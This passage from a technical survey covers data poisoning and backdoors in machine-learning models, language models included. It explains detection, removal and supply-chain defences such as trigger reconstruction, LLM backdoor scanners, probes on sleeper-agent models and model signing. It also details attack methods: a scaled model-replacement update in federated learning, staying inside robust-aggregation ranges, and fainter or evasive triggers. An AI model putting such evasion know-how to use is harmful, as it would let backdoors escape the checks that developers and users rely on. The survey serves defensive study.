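Fine-tuning is a better fit, because a pre-trained model can learn a new task from far fewer examples. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split 50,000 examples of an AI agent using software tools into 500 parts of 100. They fine-tuned a separate LoRA adapter for the same 1-billion-parameter model on each part. The adapters' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the agent issue a different valid command. That is almost the maximum possible with 500 votes.

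The main drawback is that the model is slow to use, taking 150 seconds per answer on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would restore the original speed but require much more hardware. Adapting only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but cut accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

Longer answers are harder to certify because every token depends on the ones before it. If poison changes the first token, the guarantee for the second no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker tested this with 20 models trained on human preferences between answers. With the basic vote and a 1-billion-parameter model, an average of 6.1 tokens were guaranteed to stay unchanged with one poisoned example, and 0.5 with nine. Run-off elections raised these figures to 8.1 and 0.8.

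But many changes of wording are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also certified a weaker guarantee, that an attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful text. This guarantee held for an average of 20.8 tokens with one poisoned example and 9.2 tokens with nine.

Voting also helped against attacks too large for any certificate to cover. When the researchers manipulated 10% of the preference data to make models bring up chosen subjects, such as Tesla, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against single models and at most 5.8% of the time against the vote. Splitting the data 20 ways leaves each model with a twentieth of the poisoned examples. This could partly explain the result if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the experiment didn't test that.

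Certified fine-tuning protects a developer against poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, but not against a transfer-learning attack. All 500 adapters in the tool experiment modified the same pre-trained model, so a backdoor in that model could give the attacker all 500 votes.

### When participants send updates instead of data

In federated learning, the developer never sees the training data, so it can't filter or split it. Suppose 100 builders' merchants want to train one tile classifier without sharing their photographs. In each round, a central server sends them the current model, each merchant trains it on its own photographs, and the server combines the results. With G for the current model, L_i for the model that participant i sends back, n for the number of participants and η for the server's step size, the new model is

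G_new = G + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G)

A malicious merchant could train a backdoor into its copy and send that back, but averaging with the 99 others would cancel most of it, and the shared model would soon forget the rest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues solved this problem for the attacker in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). In their model-replacement attack, the attacker exaggerates the change before sending it. If X is the backdoored model that the attacker wants everyone to have, the attacker sends

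L_attack = G + (n/η)(X − G)

If a parameter is now 2.0 and the attacker wants it to be 2.3, with n = 100 and η = 1, the attacker sends 2 + 100 × 0.3 = 32. If the honest merchants' changes add up to about zero, the new value is 2 + 30/100 = 2.3. Without the scaling, it would be 2.003. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) explains that honest changes tend to cancel out when training is nearly finished, so the attack works best then. The backdoor works immediately after that one round, and a smaller scaling factor can still be effective.

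*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as less realistic in practical systems than sending backdoored updates of ordinary size over many rounds. The slower attack needs no special access, but the backdoor may gradually fade if only one participant attacks.

### Combining updates more carefully

An update of 32 among values close to 2 is easy to spot. The simplest defence is for the server to clip updates, as DP-SGD clips gradients. If no participant may change the parameter by more than 0.3, the attacker can again move it by only 0.003.

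The server can also replace the average with a rule less affected by extreme values. Suppose four honest participants propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 to a parameter, and an attacker proposes 30. The average is 6.17. Taking the median of each parameter separately gives 0.25. Another rule, Krum, selects one participant's entire update. For n participants, of whom at most f are assumed to be attackers, Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, and selects the update with the lowest score. With n = 5 and f = 1, it also selects 0.25.

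An attacker who knows the rule can stay inside the honest range. If the attacker proposes 0.28, the two nearest updates are 0.3 and 0.25, so the proposal gets the lowest score and Krum adopts it in full. The median would also shift slightly, from the honest participants' 0.225 to 0.25. A shift that small is harmless once, but the attacker can repeat it in every round and for millions of parameters. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2020) develops attacks on robust rules of this kind.

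Robust rules can also penalise honest participants. A merchant that sells only handmade tiles would send unusual updates, and Krum would rarely select them, so the shared classifier might never learn about handmade tiles. Some systems encrypt updates so that the server sees only their sum, which protects participants' privacy but prevents the server from comparing individual updates.

*CRFL* (2021) gives a certified defence against federated backdoors. It covers the case where several attackers scale up their updates and all attack in a single round, and it treats the shared model as poisoned from then on, even if the attackers later send honest updates.

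How much this matters in practice depends on how many participants an attacker can control. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that realistic shares of compromised participants do far less harm than earlier papers had assumed. In a service that trains on 10 million phones, an attacker would need to control a million to reach 10%. The merchants' group has only 100 members, so one dishonest member makes up 1%, and a tile maker that bribed ten would control 10%.

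## Can a backdoor be found and removed in a finished model?

Anyone who downloads a model can run it and read its parameters, but usually can't see the data it was trained on. Tests on the finished model can find many simple backdoors, but they do much worse when the attacker has designed the backdoor to evade them, and nobody has a reliable way to remove a backdoor completely.

### Reconstructing the trigger

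To make an ordinary network mistake any photograph for a bird, an attacker usually has to change a large part of it. If the network has a backdoor that leads to "bird", a small patch is enough. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, used this difference to look for backdoors in image classifiers without knowing the trigger. For each category t, the defender searches for a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With the patch added, a photograph x becomes

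x′ = (1 − m)x + mp

and the defender looks for the m and p that

minimise L(x′, t) + λ‖m‖₁

averaged over some clean photographs. The first term is low when the network classifies the patched photographs as t. The second adds up the values in the mask, so it favours small or faint patches, and λ sets its weight. The network's own parameters stay fixed. In its version of the test, *Poison-then-Hide* allows 300 steps per category, stops early if the network's average confidence in t reaches 99%, and adds a third term that favours smooth masks.

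The search produces one patch per category. If one patch is much smaller than the others, its category is probably the attacker's target. The outlier rule, as *BELT* (2023) describes it, is

anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. An index above 2 counts as a backdoor. Suppose the patches for five categories have sizes 12, 46, 50, 52 and 56. The median is 50, the distances from it are 38, 4, 0, 2 and 6, and their median is 4. The index is 38 / (1.4826 × 4), or 6.4, so the first category is suspect.

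*BELT* and *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) both say that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. This confuses the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor with the chance that a clean model avoids being flagged, and even the latter is lower than 95%. If the patch sizes of clean categories followed a bell curve, about 2.3% would fall below the threshold by chance. A clean model with ten categories would then have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with 1,000 categories would almost certainly have one.

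The merchant's fine-tuned classifier has only two categories, so the two patch sizes are always equally far from their median and the index is 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. The rule can therefore never flag this classifier, however small one of the patches is. The engineer could scan the downloaded model instead, but that might miss a latent backdoor aimed at "intact", because the downloaded model has no such category to test. It would be more useful to compare the two patches with those from a classifier built on a trusted model.

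### What the search misses

Even in a clean model, a small patch can push predictions towards one category. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a reconstructed patch that works almost perfectly for a category nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one reconstructed patch looked like an aeroplane, so "aeroplane" was a reasonable classification. The search can also settle on a poor patch and miss the kind of simple sticker it was designed to find.

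Other triggers don't fit the formula because they aren't patches. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that existing methods assumed a fixed pattern in the image and failed on triggers such as a change of style. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) searched for a separate trigger for each pair of source and target categories. This caught most of the attacks tested but missed WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, and a version of BadNets in which the trigger makes the model assign images from every category to a different one.

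Attackers can also make the trigger fainter. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports an attack that adjusts the trigger's opacity. On six datasets, the anomaly index for the attacker's category ranged from 0.09 to 1.76, so the rule missed the backdoor in all six.

A backdoor can escape detection until the model is compressed. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), the full-size models generally passed a detection test called Neural Cleanse, but after compression the test flagged the backdoor in four combinations of network and dataset. Defenders should therefore scan the version that will be deployed, though Neural Cleanse was also unstable in some of these experiments.

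### Classifiers that judge other models

A defender can also train a classifier whose examples are whole models:

1. The defender trains many models of the same design, some clean and some with backdoors.
2. The defender turns each model's parameters into a list of measurements, such as the average and spread of the values in each layer.
3. The defender trains a classifier on these lists, with the labels "clean" and "backdoored".
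4. The defender applies it to the suspect model.

The last step takes very little computing because the defender doesn't have to run the suspect model on any input. The first step can take a lot of computing, and the classifier may detect only the kinds of backdoor that the defender thought to include.

The largest test of both approaches was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It began in 2020, and from 2022 it also covered removal and more types of model. Research teams submitted detectors, which the evaluators ran on models the teams had not seen. NIST hosted a public leaderboard. The models included image classifiers, language models and reinforcement-learning agents.

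*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Analysing parameters was faster and worked best on small models for which the defender had reference models, but it was much less effective on large ones, where the traces of a backdoor are statistically insignificant. Methods developed for one field rarely worked in another without a lot of extra work, so a good score on image classifiers doesn't show that a detector would work on text.

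The teams also found many "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model develops without an attacker, much like the accidental triggers that Khaddaj and colleagues described. An attacker can exploit a natural trojan in the same way as a planted trigger, so flagging one isn't exactly a false alarm, but its presence doesn't show that the supplier was dishonest.

### Pruning, fine-tuning and unlearning

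Pruning means deleting units from a network. The defender runs clean photographs through the network, records how strongly each unit responds, and deletes units, starting with those that respond least, until accuracy starts to fall. If an ink mark activates a unit that stays at 0 on every clean photograph, deleting that unit removes the backdoor without any loss of accuracy. Gu and colleagues found units of roughly this kind in their traffic-sign network. But an attacker can train the backdoor to use units that the model also needs for ordinary photographs, and then the defender can't prune the backdoor without making the model less accurate.

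It can also be hard to tell which parts to delete. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Removing certain other features suppressed it. A defender who pruned the parts that responded most to the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

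Fine-tuning on clean data is simpler but often leaves the backdoor in place, because the clean data doesn't contain the trigger. Kurita and colleagues found that a strong backdoor can survive even fine-tuning settings that make the model less accurate.

*Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) explains that in unlearning, the defender adds the reconstructed patch to clean images, keeps their true labels and trains the model on them. In the earlier ink-mark example, clean photographs left the backdoor's parameter v unchanged because they lacked the trigger. The patch switches on the unit that detects the mark, so training can reduce v. The model should lose little accuracy if the patch resembles the real trigger. If the patch looks like an aeroplane, unlearning trains the network to ignore aeroplanes, which could harm its accuracy on real ones.

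Language models add a difficulty because several phrases may activate the same backdoor, and training against one exact phrase might leave the others working. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also produce harmful answers, wherever the trigger appeared in the prompt. Latent adversarial training is an alternative that doesn't need the trigger. The trainer disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted form of this method improved backdoor removal in the models tested.

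Reese and colleagues nevertheless call complete removal an unsolved problem. The methods in TrojAI reduced the threat, but a defender could not be sure that no backdoor remained.

### Probes on *Sleeper Agents*

In 2024, a few months after publishing *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic reported a simple way to detect when those models were about to misbehave. The researchers gave a model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded its internal activity a each time. The difference gives a direction

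w = a(yes) − a(no)

and the score of any later prompt is w · a(prompt). This is a linear probe. Given one prompt that would set off the backdoor and one that wouldn't, it gave the first a higher score more than 99% of the time. It used no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and it worked across several base models, triggers and training methods.

The result is of limited use to an engineer inspecting a downloaded model, because the probe gives a high score only when the prompt contains the trigger, which the engineer doesn't know. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, a requirement they consider unrealistic. A probe could instead monitor a model in use and stop it when an attacker supplies the trigger.

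Even then, the high scores come from models that researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger, which may have made the signal unusually clear. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the signal may not appear in other model families, or if an attacker has trained the backdoor to evade a known probe.

### Scanning language models for triggers

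Neural Cleanse doesn't transfer easily to text. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than 10²² possible five-token triggers and no short list of categories to check one by one. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that large language models had made traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

Less than two weeks later, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids most of this search. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on:

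1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The output often contains pieces of the poisoned data.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that recur in at least a third of a group.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
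4. It keeps the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger:

score = γA + δH + ζD

A is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the fragment, meaning how much the model draws on the fragment when processing the other words. It tends to be low for a trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output, which falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. D measures how likely the model's normal answer still is, which also falls. The lowest scores are therefore the most suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each measure.

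The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them the trigger produced a fixed hostile phrase, and the scanner caught 36. In the other six it produced insecure code, and the scanner caught five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. They also tested two earlier detectors, BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger, and ICLScan, which checks how easily examples in a prompt can give the model a new, dummy backdoor. The table shows the percentage of fixed-phrase models that each detector caught in the four model families on which the researchers compared them.

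| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 83 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67 |
| Distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67 | 43 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83 | 77 | 42 |

Both rival methods did worse than their developers had claimed, and ICLScan worked only when the researchers gave it an exact description of what the backdoor did. The comparison with BAIT is approximate, because 43%, 92% and 77% don't correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12 models, though they would fit 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13.

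The tests were also fairly favourable to the scanner. Half the examples used to plant each fixed-phrase backdoor were poisoned, which gives the model many chances to memorise them. An attacker who slipped 250 documents into billions of tokens of pre-training text might leave much less to extract. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes nothing about the target behaviour, but they used different weights for the two kinds of backdoor. When testing the second kind, they also counted flaws in code in step 4, so a backdoor that stole passwords would need another check.

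Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't inspect a model that a company offers only as an online service. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

Triggers with no fixed wording are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind step 1 on a model that misbehaved when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The test covered only memorisation, not the complete scanner, but it suggests that an attacker could avoid detection by using a subject or a tone as the trigger.

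Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct backdoor triggers from a model's internal activity, assuming that the defender already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also did not test their scanner against an attacker who knew how it worked. They acknowledge that such an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would make a partly reconstructed trigger useless.

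### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a sharing site hosts 10,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors. A scanner that catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones will flag, on average, 9.5 of the 10 and 499.5 of the other 9,990. That makes about 10 true alarms among about 509. With b for the share of models that have backdoors, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

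db / (db + f(1 − b))

or about 1.9% in this case. Catching every backdoored model would barely change that. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%.

This makes Microsoft's 13 clean models a very small sample. If the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all 13. Showing that the true rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

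A second scanner with the same error rates would reduce the 509 alarms to about 34, of which nine would be true, if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. But a natural weakness might well cause false alarms in both scanners.

Trigger reconstruction gives the defender a candidate trigger to test, so the site can discard an alarm if the trigger does nothing. A classifier that classifies models by their parameters gives only a label, which is much harder to check. The merchant has an easier decision than the site, because it can choose another free model without finding out whether the alarm was true.

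### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain widely accepted assumptions in cryptography hold. "Undetectable" means that no test that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish a backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Their attacker is a contractor who trains the classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the contractor slightly change any input so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. For example, a bank's loan classifier might approve any applicant who altered the last few digits of the requested amount in the right way.

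"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two kinds of construction. The first uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A malicious contractor hired to train a classifier adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if so, changes the answer. Without the key, no one can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This works for any classifier, as long as secure signatures exist, and the backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent. But someone who can read the model's parameters, rather than only query it, might notice the extra component.

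The second kind of backdoor remains hidden even from a defender who has all the parameters and the training data. The contractor runs the agreed training method on the agreed data, but secretly chooses the random numbers the method uses. For one method, random Fourier features, detecting the backdoor would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For a simple network with one hidden layer, it would require finding a planted clique, a group of points that are all connected to one another, hidden in a random graph.

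Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. When the defender can read the model's parameters, they prove this only for two simple types of model, so it remains open whether a modern image network or language model can contain a backdoor that such a defender could not detect. The proofs still show that no scanner can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model.

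Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if ordinary training on poisoned labels can plant a backdoor, a defender can use the same training to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. The defender needs as many labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers as the attacker used.

In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But a developer who has just downloaded a model has no examples of its trigger, and finding some is usually the hardest step. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who edit parameters or choose the random numbers, so it doesn't contradict the earlier proofs.

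### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one, for example by adding random noise to each input to try to destroy the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues found in 2022 that this works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make the backdoor withstand it.

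Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a stronger method for some tasks. Suppose the merchant buys a model that prices orders at £3 a tile. It prices almost every order correctly, but a backdoor makes it give a very low price for exactly 700 tiles. When an order for 700 tiles arrives, the merchant picks a random number, say 500, and uses the model to price 1,200 tiles and 500 tiles. The prices are £3,600 and £1,500, and the difference is £2,100, the correct price for 700. The merchant never enters 700 tiles into the model, and the attacker couldn't predict which orders the merchant would enter instead.

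The full method chooses several random inputs that each look ordinary, so the model is probably right about each one, and combines the model's answers. It needs no access to the parameters, so it works even against undetectable backdoors. The proof holds however the attacker built the model, but only if the correct answers are close to a linear function (like the price of tiles) or a polynomial. A related method produces a whole clean model for another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees.

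Nobody has shown that image classification fits any of these patterns. Two photographs of tiles don't add up to a third the way two orders do, so the merchant could use this method to protect its prices but not its crack detector.

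## Which safeguards do the frameworks recommend, and what do they stop?

The frameworks mostly recommend safeguards that protect a developer's own data and computers. These safeguards do little against a backdoor that the supplier put into a model before publishing it. Signatures and safer file formats completely stop some other attacks.

### OWASP's five measures against transfer-learning attacks

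OWASP's entry on transfer-learning attacks (ML07) recommends five measures: monitoring and updating the training datasets, using trusted datasets, isolating models, using differential privacy and running regular security audits. Suppose the merchant's engineer has downloaded a classifier with an ink-mark backdoor and adopts all five.

Monitoring the 4,000 photographs would not reveal the backdoor, because the photographs are clean and the backdoor is in the downloaded parameters. Adding newer clean photographs wouldn't help much either, since none of them would show the ink mark. In OWASP's example, an attacker trains a face recognition model on manipulated pictures and a security firm ends up using it. Trusted datasets wouldn't prevent this either, because the attacker chooses the training data.

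OWASP uses "model isolation" to mean measures such as keeping the training environment separate from the environment where the finished model runs. This can stop an intruder in one from reaching the other, but the merchant would move the backdoor between them when it deployed the classifier. Differential privacy limits the influence of each training example, but in this case no training example caused the backdoor. OWASP claims that differential privacy can help stop malicious knowledge from passing between models but doesn't explain how.

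An audit could catch the backdoor only if the auditor tested the downloaded model. An audit limited to passwords, storage and access rights would miss it. OWASP doesn't specify what the audit should cover, which is surprising because it lists the insecure sharing of pre-trained models among the weaknesses behind ML07.

Some of OWASP's other entries are more useful to the merchant. OWASP recommends checking the digital signatures of software packages and using repositories that vet what they host (ML06), and both measures also apply to models. It also recommends having several people label the data, which would expose a dishonest labeller, and testing the model on separate data, which mostly catches availability poisoning (ML02). Its advice on model poisoning (ML10) is weaker. It includes regularisation, which penalises large parameters during training but can't help if the attacker alters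 the parameters afterwards.

For models downloaded from less trusted sources, OWASP's AI Exchange suggests listing the model's layers without loading it, looking for unexpected components, and then running it in an isolated environment while watching for suspicious system commands or network traffic. These checks could reveal malicious code or a strange architecture. A backdoor in ordinary weights would probably pass them because it adds no layers and sends nothing over the network.

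### MITRE's mitigations and NIST's advice

MITRE ATLAS lists mitigations alongside attack techniques. The mitigations most relevant to poisoning are sanitising training data, recording where datasets came from, validating models, signing code and maintaining an AI bill of materials.

Sanitising protects the merchant's photographs but not the model it downloaded. Validation can catch a backdoor in that model if the tests happen to include the trigger or if the engineer runs a backdoor scanner, though a scanner would miss some backdoors. Code signing shows that nobody has altered a program since its author signed it.

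An AI bill of materials lists everything used to build a system. According to PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS entries, it can include the source of each dataset and a complete record of changes, and it helps an organisation respond quickly when someone reports a vulnerability. The merchant would still need someone to notice a problem before it could use these records. If researchers discovered a backdoor in a public image classifier, the merchant could check whether its own software was built on that version. If someone noticed a suspicious answer, a record of which maker supplied each tile would help the merchant trace the answer back to the photographs.

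These records are only as reliable as the information suppliers provide. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* names the unclear provenance of AI models as a supply-chain risk, and OWASP warns that false or incomplete provenance claims limit the records' usefulness.

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to treat models as untrusted components. The developer designs the rest of the system so that a wrong answer does limited harm, rather than trying to prove that the model is clean. The merchant could let the classifier sort tiles but have staff inspect a random sample of those it passes. This works even against backdoors that no scanner can detect, because it doesn't depend on finding them.

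### The government guidance of May 2025

The most detailed government advice on poisoned data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to review the advice, which isn't binding.

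Many of its ten general practices, such as encryption and secure deletion, are ordinary data security. For poisoning, the most relevant practices are recording where data came from, hashing it and having each person who changes it sign the new version. The agencies also suggest storing training data in a signed database that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. They advise developers to check the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails. At the merchant's, these measures could expose an employee who secretly changed labels after the staff had approved them. They wouldn't expose a tile maker that had prepared its tiles before delivery, because the poison would be in the original photographs.

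For pre-trained models, the agencies want suppliers to certify that the training set contained no known compromised data, and they urge caution with models that lack such assurances. A large customer might get this promise in a contract, but the merchant is using a free download and has little bargaining power. Even an honest certificate would not cover poison that nobody had found yet.

Some of the advice fits poorly with later evidence. The agencies recommend adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are few of them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues reported that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data. In 2026, Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. The agencies do acknowledge that adding data does nothing for an already trained model.

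They also suggest that gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to be natural drift, and that abrupt changes are more likely to be an attack. That rule would miss a tile maker that added a little poison with every delivery. It would also miss most backdoors, which don't affect performance until the trigger appears.

For data from the open web, the agencies propose checking for consensus across websites. A developer might accept an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them. This makes attacks that rely on buying expired domains more expensive. But a program that posts the same comment on thousands of sites, or a network that publishes millions of articles, also creates this consensus. Developers would therefore have to count independent authors, which is much harder than counting websites.

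### What does a model signature prove?

The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the signature format that followed in June. Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder and puts the hashes in a list.
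2. The publisher signs the list with a private key, which nobody else should have.
3. The user downloads the model, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.
4. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key.

If the checks succeed, the user knows that the holder of the key signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. This protects against an attacker who breaks into a sharing site and replaces a trusted model, or who alters the files on their way to the user.

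A signature doesn't show that the training was clean. A publisher can sign a model that it unknowingly trained on poisoned data, or one that it backdoored itself. In its claims for signing, Google (2025) assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. Maruseac and colleagues say that OpenSSF wants to add information about training data to the format. Users could then verify what the publisher claimed about its data, but not whether the claim was true.

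The user also has to know whose signature to expect. Mithril could have signed PoisonGPT under the misspelt name it used for the upload. The signature would have been valid, and only a user who checked it against the real group's identity would have noticed the difference.

Stolen accounts are another weakness. Sigstore, a signing service that works with the OpenSSF format, issues short-lived certificates to publishers who log in through an existing online account. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the service accepts a valid login from a trusted provider as proof of identity, so someone who took over a publisher's account could sign a tampered model in the publisher's name. Sigstore records every certificate in a public log, so the publisher could discover the forgery, though perhaps not before people had downloaded the model.

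### Files that the signature doesn't cover

Publishers sometimes sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes the unsigned templates and other files around the model. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature whenever the model runs prevents this attack, but the paper reports that open model hubs rarely do this, because people treat templates as code they can freely edit. The OpenSSF format can cover all the files if the publisher includes them.

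A signature also stops matching as soon as anyone modifies the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every transformation requires new hashes and a new signature. When the merchant fine-tunes the model it downloaded, the publisher's signature doesn't cover the resulting classifier, so the merchant has to sign the new classifier.

This matters most for compressed language models, because the person who compresses a model often isn't the one who trained it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for running compressed models on one's own computer. None of the 198 that contained a model file included enough detail about the compression for an outsider to repeat it under the same conditions and check that the result was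 identical.

The missing information can often be recovered. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce the compressed files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. The published details weren't enough to reproduce the main type of file they tested, but once they worked out two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor.

An exact match shows that whoever compressed the model did so faithfully. It gives no protection if the original weights were malicious, as Liu and Tsai acknowledge. If an attacker designed a backdoor to appear only after compression, faithful compression would reproduce the backdoor.

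### What do safer file formats prevent?

Unlike pickle, formats such as safetensors store only the parameters and a description of how they are arranged, so opening the file runs no code. This stops attacks like those in the two pickle models ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face.

The safetensors format does not restrict parameter values, so PoisonGPT's false output about the moon landing and the ink-mark backdoor would both work just as well in it.

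Safe weights can also come with unsafe code, like the program bundled with the fake Llama model. Besides choosing a safer format, a developer should therefore block a model's bundled code from running, or at least read it first.

### How widely do people use signatures and provenance records?

By 2026, some large publishers were signing their models, but few users had an automatic way to check the signatures. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, using the OpenSSF format. IBM's *Signature verification* gives instructions for checking the signatures on its Granite models by hand. OpenSSF reports working with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, on a prototype that automatically signs models when their authors upload them. In August 2026, OWASP's AI Exchange still described a signing standard as work in progress, more than a year after OpenSSF had published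 one.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that KServe, a widely used platform for running models, usually downloads a model's weights from storage when it starts, without verifying them. Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, has proposed checking hashes and signatures during the download, but the proposal was still under review in July 2026.

Kliukovkin found that calculating the hashes used to check files added less than 0.1% to the delivery time when done during the download, but up to 53% when done in a separate pass afterwards. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification* argues that ordinary processors are too slow to sign and verify very large models at every stage, and proposes using graphics processors instead. That may be true within a training system, but Kliukovkin's figures suggest that the time it takes needn't stop anyone from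 checking a download.

Provenance records are incomplete too. An outsider could obtain the inputs to the compression, such as the original weights, for 148 of the 198 compressed models that Liu and Tsai examined. Only 19 of the models' descriptions stated which version of the compression software the publisher had used.

### What does the EU AI Act require?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data and on "pre-trained components used in training". The Act calls the first data poisoning and the second model poisoning. Its definition of model poisoning is closer than NIST's to describing a transfer-learning attack.

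The article doesn't prescribe signatures, scans or any other method. The phrase "where appropriate" also leaves providers to judge which measures a system needs, at least until regulators or courts interpret it.

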